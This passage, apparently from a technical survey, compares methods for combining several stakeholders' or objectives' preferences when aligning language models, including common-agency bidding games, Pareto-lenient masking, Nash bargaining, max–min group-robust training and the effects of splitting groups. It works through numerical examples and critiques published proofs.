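The numbers in this example are new calculations from Chen and colleagues' definitions, because they don't solve a small case by hand. Two responses have equal reference probabilities, and $\tau = 0.1$. The first principal values the first response at 1 and the second at 0. The second principal values the first response at 0 and the second at either 1 or 0.5.

Let $p$ be the probability of the first response. The best-reply formula says that the first principal keeps $0.1/(1-p)$ on its favourite and the second keeps $0.1/p$ on its own. If both value their favourites at 1, the solution is $p = 0.5$, so each keeps 0.2 and offers 0.8. If the second principal's value is 0.5, the equilibrium solves

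$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 5 - \frac{1}{1-p} + \frac{1}{p}$$

which gives $p \approx 0.796$.

| | Second principal's value is 1 | Second principal's value is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First principal's offer | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Second principal's offer | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Probability of the first response | 50% | 80% |
| Probability if the weighted rewards are simply added | 50% | 99.3% |
| First principal's payoff after paying | 0.10 | 0.39 |
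| Second principal's payoff after paying | 0.10 | 0.03 |

When the two values are equal, the offers cancel out and the model does what it would have done without them. Each principal ends up with 0.10, but would have had 0.50 if neither had made an offer. *Common Agency and Coordination* describes the same problem in its model of lobbying, where the lobbies end up in a prisoners' dilemma and the government captures all the gain available to them.

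When the principals' values differ, the weaker principal does much better in the game than it would if the values were simply added. The stronger principal has no reason to offer its full value of 1, because an offer of 0.51 already gets it its way most of the time. The two offers differ by only 0.14, although the values differ by 0.5.

This moderation comes entirely from the ban on negative offers. If principals could also charge for responses, as in Bernheim and Whinston's model, the equilibrium would be the policy obtained by adding the weighted rewards, with probabilities of 50% and 99.3%. In the balanced case, each principal could promise 0.5 for its favourite response and charge 0.5 for the other. The offers would cancel, so neither principal would pay anything and both would keep 0.50.

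### Finding the equilibrium, and what the theorems cover

CAGE searches for the equilibrium by repeated best replies. In each round, every principal uses a standard optimisation solver to find its best offers against the others' offers from the previous round. The search stops when the offers barely change. If it runs out of rounds first, CAGE reports that it found no equilibrium. In the balanced case above, both principals start at zero and offer 0.20, then 0.36, 0.50 and 0.61, each trying to outbid the other, until they settle at 0.80.

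Under the convergence theorem, if the offers settle, then to a first approximation no principal can improve its payoff by a small permitted change. Chen and colleagues also show that the search converges from nearby starting points when each round shrinks small errors, and they acknowledge that it can fail otherwise. Both cases in the table meet this condition.

Their uniqueness theorem states that the game has only one equilibrium policy and one equilibrium total. The proof relies on Bernheim and Whinston's result that the total is always the smallest that can produce the resulting behaviour. That result requires principals to be able to cancel each other's offers, which they can't do here because negative offers are banned. In the balanced case, the total isn't the smallest possible, because the principals offer 0.8 for each response to produce a policy that needs no offers. Both cases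 have a single equilibrium, but the published proof doesn't establish uniqueness for longer lists of tokens.

There is a similar problem with the claim that the equilibrium maximises one combined score. With $J$ principals, the score is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\sum_j w_j q_j(y) \;-\; J\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;-\; J\max_y\Big\{-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big\}$$

In the unequal case, the policy with the highest score gives the first response 56% of the time, but the equilibrium policy gives it 80% of the time. The proof drops a term that it treats as constant, but the term depends on the policy. This error undermines the main reason for thinking that common-agency games avoid the general difficulty of computing equilibria with several players. Small cases are still easy to solve, but a developer can't solve the game by maximizing this single score.

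By a further theorem, small errors in the rewards cause only small changes in the policy if $\tau$ exceeds a large multiple of the net values the principals keep. But a principal that pays for a token keeps a net value of at least $\tau$ on it, so this condition can hold only when no principal pays for any token. The equilibrium may well be stable in practice when principals do pay, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

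### Tests with two and three objectives

Chen and colleagues tested CAGE on Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts from a safety dataset. They varied the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness and scored the answers with two reward models. Each setting of the weights gives one point, whose coordinates are the average helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

Hypervolume summarises these points in one number. With two objectives, each point forms a rectangle with a fixed reference point at the opposite corner, and the hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover together. If the reference point is (0, 0), the points (3, 1) and (1, 3) cover an area of 5, and adding (2, 2) raises it to 6. A large hypervolume means the method offers good trade-offs across the range of weights. The hypervolume doesn't show whether the trade-off at any particular weight is fair, and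 it depends on the reference point and the units of the scores.

| Method | How it combines the objectives | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE | Common-agency game | 261.26 |
| MOD | Blends two separately trained models | 114.05 |
| GenARM | Adds the outputs of two reward models | 110.66 |
| PARM | Uses one reward model that takes the weights as input | 102.64 |

CAGE's hypervolume is 129% higher than the best baseline's, although Chen and colleagues report an improvement of more than 200%. CAGE also beat GenARM on the larger Alpaca-65B, scoring 356.32 to 262.23, while still using 7-billion-parameter reward models.

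It is less clear that the game produces the gain. CAGE uses GenARM's reward models but divides the offers by $\tau = 0.1$, which multiplies their effect by ten, so the gain may come from stronger steering. Adding the same rewards with the same $\tau$, without the game, would separate the two explanations, but Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison. All the methods also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the game can change the text only where it changes which token is most likely. In the unequal case above, greedy decoding returns the first response whether its probability is 80% or 99.3%, so the game's moderating effect doesn't change the output.

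CAGE's gain nearly disappears when the three objectives are helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. On 200 prompts and 31 settings of the weights, its hypervolume was 7.26, compared with 7.17 for GenARM. CAGE did clearly better at trading off helpfulness against humour, but worse at trading off harmlessness against humour. Chen and colleagues suggest that the base model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, was already so harmless that the game could add little there.

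CAGE is also slow. Solving a game for every token raised the time per prompt to 67 seconds, compared with 22 for GenARM.

### Groups in place of objectives

Each of these principals is a reward model, not a group of people, and has already averaged its annotators' disagreements before the game begins. If most annotators consider a blunt political answer harmless and a minority doesn't, the minority has no principal to bid for its view.

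The user also sets the weights. In some of the three-objective tests, harmlessness has a weight of zero, which forces all of the harmlessness principal's offers to zero. This is reasonable when only the user is affected, but a harmlessness objective often represents other people, who have no say over its weight.

The mathematics allows a principal to be a group. In the three-group example, each group can bid on whole responses, with its population share as its importance weight. With a uniform reference policy and $\tau = 0.1$, each group pays only for its favourite response, and the groups offer 0.11, 0.12 and 0.06 respectively.

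| Method, with $\tau = 0.1$ | $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled preference game | 44%, 32%, 24% | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Weighted values simply added | 38%, 48%, 14% | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Common-agency game | 38%, 40%, 22% | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

G3, the smallest group, does better under the common-agency game than under addition, while the other two groups do worse. G3 does better still under the pooled game, but at G2's expense.

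Small groups can also drop out of the bidding. A group bids only if its weighted value for some response exceeds its average payoff by more than $\tau$. When the three responses are about equally likely, a group with less than 20% of the population bids nothing. Its outcome then depends on the reference policy and the other groups' bids. Because each principal bids only for itself, splitting a group into several principals can also change the outcome.

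Using groups as principals would require each group to have a reward model that can judge unfinished text. CAGE runs its games one token at a time, so a group that cares about the final answer would have to know which next token leads towards it. The reward models would also need to score text on a common scale. Otherwise, doubling every score from G2's model would make G2 bid more, even though its preferences hadn't changed.

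### A coalition that discounts the losers

In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) take a more cooperative approach, which they call Pareto-Lenient Consensus. The members are again objectives, but they don't bid. The method changes how training combines their judgements when some objectives gain and another loses.

Tan and colleagues worry that training can stall. If one objective pulls the model in one direction and the others pull it back equally hard, the weighted sum of the pulls is zero and the model stops improving. They argue that training should allow one objective to get worse temporarily, because this may lead to a better policy.

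For each token, training estimates every objective's advantage $A_k$, which is how much better the token turned out for that objective than expected. The method first adds up the advantages of all the other objectives:

$$S_{-k} = \frac{\sum_{j\neq k} w_j A_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{j\neq k} w_j^2}}$$

If objective $k$ loses and this sum is not negative, the method multiplies the loss by a mask:

$$m_k = \frac{2}{1+e^{S_{-k}/T}}$$

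Otherwise the mask is 1. The model then trains on $\sum_k w_k m_k A_k$. The loss counts in full when the others gain nothing, and counts for less as their gains grow. The temperature $T$ sets how quickly this happens.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, another language model rated the method's answers 7.49 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. Answers from the best rival way of combining the two objectives averaged 7.03. With humour as a third objective, the method's hypervolume was about 35% higher than the strongest baseline's. Without the mask, training levelled off at lower rewards.

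The temperature affects which objective benefits. In one test, the reward for humour was 0.97 and the reward for helpfulness was 1.71 at $T = 0.01$, but at $T = 0.05$ they were 1.69 and 0.83. The totals are nearly the same, so a developer who tuned the temperature for the total alone would barely notice that the higher reward had shifted from helpfulness to humour.

One sample answer shows the risk of discounting a loss. When asked whether to skip paying a ticket, the model answered yes, called ticket costs a common form of unfair taxation, and then recommended paying all fees the law requires.

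### When the losing objective belongs to a minority

The mask depends on how much the other groups gain, not on the size of the loss. For example, a response might give two of three equally weighted groups an advantage of 1 and the third a loss of 3. The weighted sum is −0.33, so ordinary training would make the response less likely. With $T = 0.5$, the mask shrinks the loss to about 11% of its original size and the sum becomes 0.56, so training makes the response more likely. The third group's loss would have to exceed about 18 for training to make the response less likely, compared with 2 without the mask.

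The three-group example shows the same effect with milder preferences. Suppose the three responses start out equally likely, each response is a single token, and each group's weight is its population share. The table gives the combined advantage of each response at the first training step.

| Response | No mask | $T = 0.5$ | $T$ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.025 | 0.095 | 0.200 |
| $y_2$ | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.175 |
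| $y_3$ | −0.075 | −0.018 | 0.125 |

$y_2$ leads without the mask, but adding the mask puts $y_1$ ahead because the method then discounts G2's dislike of $y_1$. At very low temperatures, the method counts only the group that gains from a response, so it ranks responses by the size of the group that likes each one best.

A coalition can hold a minority of the weight. With only two objectives, as in most of the tests, the coalition is a single objective, and its weight cancels out of the formula for $S_{-k}$. An objective with 10% of the weight can then cause the losses of one with 90% to be discounted. This may do little harm when the objectives are humour and helpfulness and one user wants both. If the objectives instead represented two groups of people, each group would regularly have its losses discounted for the other's benefit.

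Tan and colleagues describe the leniency as temporary, since the mask returns to 1 as the others' gains shrink. Their convergence proof assumes that the advantages fade near the end of training, and they accept that the mask could stay active for long periods in noisy settings. Their definition of a stalled policy also covers fair compromises, because it includes any balance point at which the other objectives could gain by making one worse off. Suppose one person wants a dial at 1, another wants it at −1, and each loses the square of the distance from their preferred setting. Setting the dial to 0 gives the lowest total loss, but the definition classes it as a stalled point to escape, because moving the dial either way would help one of them.

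If the losing objective represented a minority, its members would have to trust that training would eventually make up for their losses. The masking rule does not track past losses or guarantee anyone a minimum.

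## How does bargaining between stakeholders differ from equilibrium?

Nash set out the bargaining problem in 1950. It has two ingredients: the set $\mathcal{S}$ of utility combinations that the parties could reach together, and the disagreement point $d = (d_1, \dots, d_n)$, which lists the parties' fallbacks, or what each gets if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the gains:

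$$\max_{u \in \mathcal{S},\; u \ge d}\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - d_i)$$

*Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* notes that theorists usually assume $\mathcal{S}$ is closed and convex to ensure a unique solution. Language models meet the convexity condition because they can randomise, so any mixture of two available policies is also available.

### Four axioms and one formula

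Nash didn't start from the product. He started from four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, which *S2T-RLHF* (2026) lists as follows:

- Pareto efficiency: no other feasible outcome makes one party better off without making another worse off.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from every party's side, all parties gain equally.
- Scale invariance: measuring one party's utility in different units doesn't change the chosen outcome.
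- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing outcomes that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their choice.

Only the product rule meets all four. To prove this, we rescale the utilities so that every fallback is 0 and the outcome with the highest product gives each party a gain of 1. No feasible outcome can then have total gains above $n$, because a small move towards it would raise the product. We then enlarge the problem to include every combination of gains that adds up to at most $n$. This larger problem is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency require a gain of 1 for everyone. Independence lets us remove the added outcomes without changing the choice, and scale invariance lets us return to the original units.

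A bargaining solution is a single joint outcome chosen according to principles. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice, but everyone may still be badly off. In one of Nash's games, both players lose 1 at the only equilibrium. If that loss is the fallback, the bargaining solution is for both to choose a, which leaves each player 2 better off. This isn't an equilibrium, because either player could then get 10 by switching to b, so someone must enforce the agreement. In alignment, a developer who trains a single model can do that.

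A bargaining solution can also emerge from a game in which nobody enforces anything during the negotiations. Suppose two parties take turns proposing how to split a pie, and each refusal shrinks it to a fraction $\delta$ of its size. A party that refuses becomes the next proposer, so the current proposer must offer as much as the other party would get by waiting. If the proposer keeps $x$, this means $1 - x = \delta x$. The proposer's share is 52.6% at $\delta = 0.9$ and 50.3% at $\delta = 0.99$. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes the general result that the split approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the parties become more patient. But the argument assumes that nobody makes threats they wouldn't carry out, which is a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium. Without that condition, any split can be an equilibrium if each side insists on it.

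### The three groups bargain

To give larger groups more influence, we can raise each group's gain to the power of its population share. This has the same effect as giving every person an equal seat at the table. With fallbacks of zero, the three groups then maximise

$$u_1^{0.40}\; u_2^{0.35}\; u_3^{0.25}$$

In this example, each response is one group's favourite, another's second choice and the third's last choice. The groups' utilities therefore add up to 1.5 under every policy, and maximising their weighted product divides that total in proportion to the weights. G1 gets 40% of 1.5, which is 0.60, and the others get 0.525 and 0.375. The policy that produces these utilities gives the three responses about 38%, 43% and 18% of the time.

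| Rule | $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled equilibrium | 50%, 20%, 30% | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Nash bargaining, population weights | 38%, 43%, 18% | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.375 |
| Nash bargaining, one seat per group | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the bargain, G2 gets 0.175 more than in the pooled equilibrium, at G3's expense, while G1 happens to get the same. G2 gains because its size now counts in its favour. In the pooled game, the probability of G2's favourite depends only on the size of G1. Moving 5% of the population from G3 to G2 lowers G2's value from 0.35 to 0.30 in the pooled game, but raises it from 0.525 to 0.60 in the bargain.

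The bargained policy is not an equilibrium of the pooled game, because a rival that always gives $y_1$ wins 54.7% of comparisons against it. The pooled equilibrium does not solve the bargaining problem either, because its weighted product is lower than the bargained policy's. The two policies differ more when there are two groups of 51% and 49% that each value only their own favourite. The bargained policy then gives the majority's favourite 51% of the time, while the pooled equilibrium always gives it.

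The number of seats in the bargaining also affects the result, as the last row of the table shows. Parties can even do worse by bargaining as one than by bargaining separately, which economists call the joint-bargaining paradox.

### What the fallback does to each party's claim

A fallback of zero means that failing to agree gives everyone the equivalent of their last choice. A developer already has a working model, so the reference policy is a natural alternative fallback. Suppose the reference policy gives the three responses with equal probability. Each group then gets 0.50, and the values already add up to 1.5. Any change that helps one group hurts another, so the only agreement that leaves nobody below their fallback is to keep the reference policy.

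There is more to negotiate if the reference policy is wasteful. Add a fourth response, a garbled answer that everyone values at 0, and suppose the reference policy gives it half the time. Each group receives its fallback plus its population share of whatever total remains:

$$u_g = d_g + w_g\Big(1.5 - \sum_h d_h\Big)$$

| Fallback | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for everyone | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.375 |
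| Half garbled, half equal chances | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Half garbled, half $y_1$ | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Equal chances | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

G2 gets half as much in the third row as in the first, although nobody's preferences have changed. The old model already tended to give blunt answers, so G1 loses little by refusing a bad deal. Bargaining from the reference policy therefore preserves any advantage that earlier training gave a group, even if that advantage came from a skewed sample of annotators.

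*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that designers must choose a fallback but usually leave it implicit. Work on training models for several objectives shows how different the choices can be. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes a method in which the objectives bargain over each parameter update and the fallback is to make no update. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) first lets the objectives compete until they reach an equilibrium, takes each objective's loss there as its fallback, and then minimises

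$$-\sum_i \log\big(\delta_i - f_i(\theta)\big)$$

Here $f_i(\theta)$ is objective $i$'s loss with parameters $\theta$, and $\delta_i$ is its loss at the equilibrium. The formula is the Nash product in logarithmic form. It improves on equilibria that leave joint gains unrealized, like the one in Nash's game. It would change nothing in the three-group example, since the pooled equilibrium's values already add up to 1.5.

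### Learning each party's preferences before combining them

So far the utilities have been known. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies a developer who must estimate them from a fixed set of comparisons, each labelled with the party that made it. In its opening example, half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The pooled comparisons are evenly split for every pair, so a single reward model can't tell the responses apart, and the developer may end up with A or C by chance. With a separate reward model for each half, the developer can see that B gives both halves 0.5, and maximizing the Nash product selects B. Tossing a coin between A and C would also give each half 0.5 on average, but this part of the analysis only allows policies that always give the same response to a prompt.

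Their method has two steps. It first fits a reward for each party $m$,

$$R_m(s,a) = \theta_m^\top \phi(s,a) + C_0$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of $d$ known features of prompt $s$ and response $a$, and $C_0$ is a constant that keeps all the values positive. The parties' parameters $\theta_m$ differ but lie in a common space of only $r$ dimensions, so each party's data help to estimate the others' rewards. The method then draws a confidence set around each estimate and scores every policy by the lowest welfare consistent with those sets. This pessimism stops the developer from choosing a response that only looks good because few people have judged it.

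"Welfare" can mean any of three things here. The Nash objective is the geometric mean of the parties' values, the utilitarian objective is their average, and the egalitarian objective is the lowest of them. All three give each party equal weight. For each, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

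with $M$ parties and $n$ comparisons from each. The coefficient $C^*$ is large when the data rarely cover the kind of response that the best policy would give. Halving the bound takes four times as much data. The learned Nash policy is also nearly Pareto efficient, at least among policies that don't randomise.

These guarantees require rewards that are linear in known features, honest feedback, and parties whose labels are correct and whose preferences persist. The parties must also vary enough to reveal all $r$ dimensions. The constant $C_0$ cancels out of every comparison, so we can't estimate it from the data, yet Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it can change which policy wins. Suppose response A is worth 1 to one party and 0.1 to another, while B is worth 0.4 and 0.3. B has the higher product, 0.12 to 0.10. If we add 0.1 to every value, A has the higher product, 0.22 to 0.20. As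 the constant grows, the Nash objective ranks policies increasingly like a plain average.

### Preferences that no reward can represent

A party whose own preferences form a cycle has no utilities to bargain with. For this case, Zhong and colleagues average the parties' margins for each pair of responses and look for the von Neumann winner, which is another name for a maximal lottery. This is the pooled equilibrium with every party weighted equally, however many comparisons it supplied. In the three-group example, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. To account for limited data, the method lowers the margin for any pair that some party has rarely compared.

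With $S$ prompts and $A$ responses, no rival beats the learned policy by an average margin of more than

$$8A\,\log\!\Big(\frac{4MSA^2}{\delta}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{n}}$$

where $C^*$ is again a measure of coverage. The bound is very loose. In Zhong and colleagues' own simulation, with one prompt, three responses and two parties, it comes to about 4.8 at their largest sample of 4,000 comparisons, although a margin can never exceed 1. It would take about 91,000 comparisons from each party before the bound ruled anything out. The method itself did far better, and its shortfall shrank towards zero as the data grew. A version that pooled all the comparisons kept a shortfall of about 0.02 because one party had supplied twice as many comparisons and so had twice the say.

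A larger simulation tested the reward-based method with 24 parties in three equal clusters, three prompts and nine responses. At every sample size, the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than estimating each party's reward separately or pooling did. With 150 comparisons from the parties that supplied the fewest, its average estimation error was 0.40, against 0.62 for separate estimation.

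The published rewards let us work out why pooling failed here. With plenty of data, the pooled model gives the same compromise response to all three prompts. The best Nash policy instead gives each cluster its favourite response on one prompt, which leaves two clusters better off and the third equally well off. Compromising on every prompt can therefore be worse for some parties and better for none than trading across prompts. A developer can arrange such trades only by keeping the parties' preferences separate. Neither simulation involves people or a language model, so they don't test whether people would accept losing on one question in return for winning on another.

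### The max–min rule as a game

The egalitarian objective is the max–min rule, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. We can write it as a zero-sum game between the policy and an adversary who chooses weights $\alpha_g$ for the groups:

$$\max_\pi \min_g u_g(\pi) \;=\; \max_\pi \min_{\alpha} \sum_g \alpha_g\, u_g(\pi)$$

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on whichever group is worst off. The groups are the adversary's options in this game, not players. In the three-group example, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time, and every group gets 0.50. The calculation doesn't use population shares, so G3 would get 0.50 even if it made up 1% of the population.

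The max–min rule protects small groups, sometimes at a large loss to everyone else. Suppose response A is worth 1 to 99% of people and 0.40 to the rest, while B is worth 0.41 to everyone. The max–min rule chooses B. Compared with A, each person in the large group loses 0.59 and each person in the small group gains 0.01. The Nash product chooses A, even when each group gets one seat regardless of its size.

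An early training method of this kind comes from Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. In place of utilities it uses the DPO loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\alpha} \sum_g \alpha_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

In each round, the algorithm samples a comparison from one group's data $\mathcal{D}_g$ and multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss. It then rescales the weights and updates the model with a step proportional to the group's new weight. Groups with high losses so far have more influence on later updates, and a correction for sample size keeps groups with little data from being underserved. If the loss is convex, as when training changes only the model's last layer, the average policy's worst-group loss approaches the best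 possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a version with the IPO loss on Gemma-2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary IPO, it had a lower worst-group loss, a higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups. The two groups that gained weight were those the model had predicted worst at the start. If the groups are numbered in the order listed, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan supplied the most data of the five. The method helps groups that are hard to predict, whether or not they are small.

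It also avoids the conflict in the three-group example. The prompt identifies the group, so the model can give Egypt and Japan different answers to the same question. The adversary then decides where the model should learn more carefully, and nobody has to accept a shared answer. The training data treat each country's most popular option as its preference, so they omit the views of people who disagree with most of their own country.

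Later work addresses some practical difficulties. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examines whether max–min training still protects a minority that supplies very little data. It learns features common to all groups so that the minority's reward model doesn't depend only on its own few comparisons. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the worst-group idea to choosing among existing system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

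*APPA* (2026) found that, on survey questions, training on the lowest of the groups' rewards produced fairly even results, but the worst-served group scored lower than it did when the weights adapted during training. The three-group example suggests one possible reason. Every response is some group's last choice, so the lowest reward is 0 for all three responses and gives training no basis for preferring one over another. The max–min rule instead compares the groups' average values over the whole policy, so a response that a group likes can make up for one that it dislikes.

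### Comparing utilities across people

The max–min rule must compare G1's 0.5 with G2's 0.5 to find the worst-off group. Many economists and philosophers object that no observation can justify this comparison. Choices can show that a person prefers one gamble to another, but not whether that person is more satisfied than someone else. Rewards fitted under Bradley–Terry have the same problem because their scale reflects how consistently people choose. A group of careful annotators gets larger rewards than a group of hasty ones with the same tastes.

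*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* uses a two-person example to show which rules depend on such comparisons. One person values a share $x$ of a pie at $x$, the other values the remainder at $\sqrt{1-x}$, and both get nothing if they disagree. The table gives the first person's share under four rules, before and after doubling all of the second person's utilities, which changes none of that person's choices. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both people the same fraction of the largest gain each could get.

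| Rule | First person's share | After doubling the second person's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | 67% | 67% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 62% | 62% |
| Max–min | 62% | 83% |
| Highest total | 75% | 0% |

If one person's utilities are doubled, max–min gives that person less of the pie, and maximising the total gives them all of it. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions stay the same, because the doubling multiplies every Nash product by 2 and leaves the fractions in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule unchanged.

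Of the welfare functions that Zhong and colleagues consider, only Nash welfare is unaffected by the units of each party's utility, and only the utilitarian average is unaffected by where each party's zero lies. Nash welfare also becomes unaffected by the zero points if it measures each party's gain over a fallback. Their main method instead adds the same $C_0$ to every party's reward, so doubling $\theta_m$ for one party doesn't simply double that party's values, and the chosen policy can change. If they subtracted the reference policy's value from each value instead, $C_0$ would cancel and the scale of $\theta_m$ would no longer matter, but the result would depend on the reference policy, as described above.

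Nash bargaining still requires information about how each party ranks gambles. If G2 valued its second choice at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the bargain would change, but the pooled equilibrium would stay the same. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) proposes a mediator who needs less information and asks each party only which direction it would like the outcome to move.

Rules that don't compare utilities between people also can't account for one group having much more at stake. Suppose a blunt political answer put G2's members in danger but only irritated everyone else. Multiplying all of G2's utilities by ten to reflect this would change neither the Nash bargain nor the pooled equilibrium. A developer who wants the danger to count has to compare the groups' stakes directly, either by giving G2 a larger weight or by ruling out the answer before bargaining starts.

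## Does it matter whether a group counts as one player or several?

Suppose G2's members belong to an association with three regional branches, and the association registers each branch as a separate stakeholder. The people and their preferences stay the same, but the developer's list now has five entries instead of three. Under several of the rules described so far, this alone changes how the model behaves. Figures below without a named source are new calculations, mostly on the three-group example.

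### Registering G2 three times

The effect is clearest when each registered player gets one vote, whatever its size. With three players, each response beats one alternative by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so the pooled equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. If G2 registers three times, it holds three of the five votes, so its favourite, $y_2$, beats both alternatives and the equilibrium always gives $y_2$.

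The Nash product becomes $u_1 u_2^3 u_3$. Dividing the total value of 1.5 in proportion to seats would give G2 a value of 0.90, but that would require a negative probability for $y_1$. The best feasible policy gives $y_1$, G2's last choice, zero probability. The probability $p$ of $y_2$ then solves $1 + 2p - 5p^2 = 0$, so $p \approx 0.69$.

| Rule | G2 is one player | G2 is three players | G2's value, before and after | Three players, total weight fixed |
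|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled equilibrium | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.50, 1.00 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Nash product | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0%, 69%, 31% | 0.50, 0.84 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| One player's policy drawn at random | 33%, 33%, 33% | 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.50, 0.70 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Max–min rule | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.50, 0.50 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

The last column shows a simple fix, in which the three branches share G2's original vote. Each then counts for a third of a vote, and the split changes nothing. The max–min rule doesn't need the fix, because the lowest of several values stays the same when one of them appears three times.

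A single extra registration gives G2 two of four votes, enough to tie any comparison it would otherwise lose. Always giving $y_2$ is then an equilibrium of the pooled game, with a value of 1.00 for G2. Giving $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each is also an equilibrium, with a value of 0.50 for G2. Which one users get would depend on the training method or its starting point.

Maximal lotteries are sensitive to extra registrations because they treat all voters alike. The margins that Maura-Rivero and colleagues use are counts of voters, and one condition they cite in the rule's favour is anonymity, meaning that no individual's preferences get special weight. Anonymity is attractive when the list of voters is correct, but it also means that a voter entered twice counts twice.

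### Free-riding among principals

In a common-agency game, where principals pay a shared model to favour certain responses, splitting a group has the opposite effect. In one example, two responses have equal reference probabilities, and $\tau = 0.1$. One group values the first response at 1 and the second at 0, and nobody opposes it. If the group splits into $n$ equal principals, each values the first response at $1/n$, so the total stays at 1.

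If principal $i$ offers $b_i$ and the offers add up to $Y$, the first response has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-Y/\tau})$. Principal $i$'s payoff is $p\,(1/n - b_i)$. Like any principal that pays for a response, it does best to keep its average payoff plus $\tau$ on that response:

$$\frac1n - b_i = p\,\Big(\frac1n - b_i\Big) + \tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (1-p)\Big(\frac1n - b_i\Big) = \tau$$

Adding this up over all $n$ principals gives

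$$(1-p)(1-Y) = n\tau$$

The right side grows with $n$, so the total offer has to fall.

| Number of principals | Total offer | Probability of the first response | Combined payoff after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.876 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.772 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.586 | 0.57 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

This is free-riding, because when one of two principals raises its offer, both benefit from the higher probability but only one pays. Each therefore offers less than would be best for the two together. With five principals, the first small payment is worth no more to any of them than it costs, so nobody pays and the model behaves as if the group didn't exist. Adding the weighted rewards instead would make the model give the first response more than 99.99% of the time, however many principals the group had.

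Splitting a group into several players also helps check the theorems that Chen and colleagues prove for CAGE, because two of their proofs imply different results for the split. One uses a combined score that multiplies the KL penalty by the number of principals, which gives 0.745 for two principals and 0.558 for four, instead of 0.772 and 0.586. This proof wrongly treats one term as constant. That term is multiplied by the number of principals minus one, so it drops out for a single principal, the only case where the score gives the right answer. Their uniqueness proof uses a different score, which has no such multiplier and depends only on the principals' total value, so it would give 0.876 for any number of principals. The equation above matches neither score, but it follows from the first-order condition in their stability proof.

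A group can lose more from being split when other groups are bidding too. In the three-group example with population shares as weights, G2 gets 0.51 as a single principal. If it is split into two principals with half the weight each, the policy changes from about 38%, 40% and 22% to about 50%, 24% and 25%, and G2's value falls to 0.37. If it is split into three, G2 stops bidding and gets 0.33. G1 and G3 both gain.

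A developer could cause this unintentionally by replacing a single "harmlessness" objective with separate ones for privacy, insults and dangerous advice, and dividing the old weight among them. If the new objectives all favour the same response, they will together bid less for it than the old objective did, even though their total weight is the same. An undivided helpfulness objective loses nothing, so the model may be less cautious than the developer expects.

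Giving every copy the group's full weight helps only slightly. Two principals who each value the first response at 1 get it 88.8% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a single principal with the same value. A single principal with a value of 2 would get it 94.2% of the time. No number of copies can push the probability above 90%, because at that point a further payment costs each of them more than they gain from it.

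A better remedy is for each of the $n$ principals to pay $1/n$ of the group's total offer. Each principal's payoff is then $p(1-Y)/n$, which is highest exactly when the group's combined payoff is highest, so the probability returns to 0.876. But the developer must know which principals belong together, and the CAGE rules don't include that information.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

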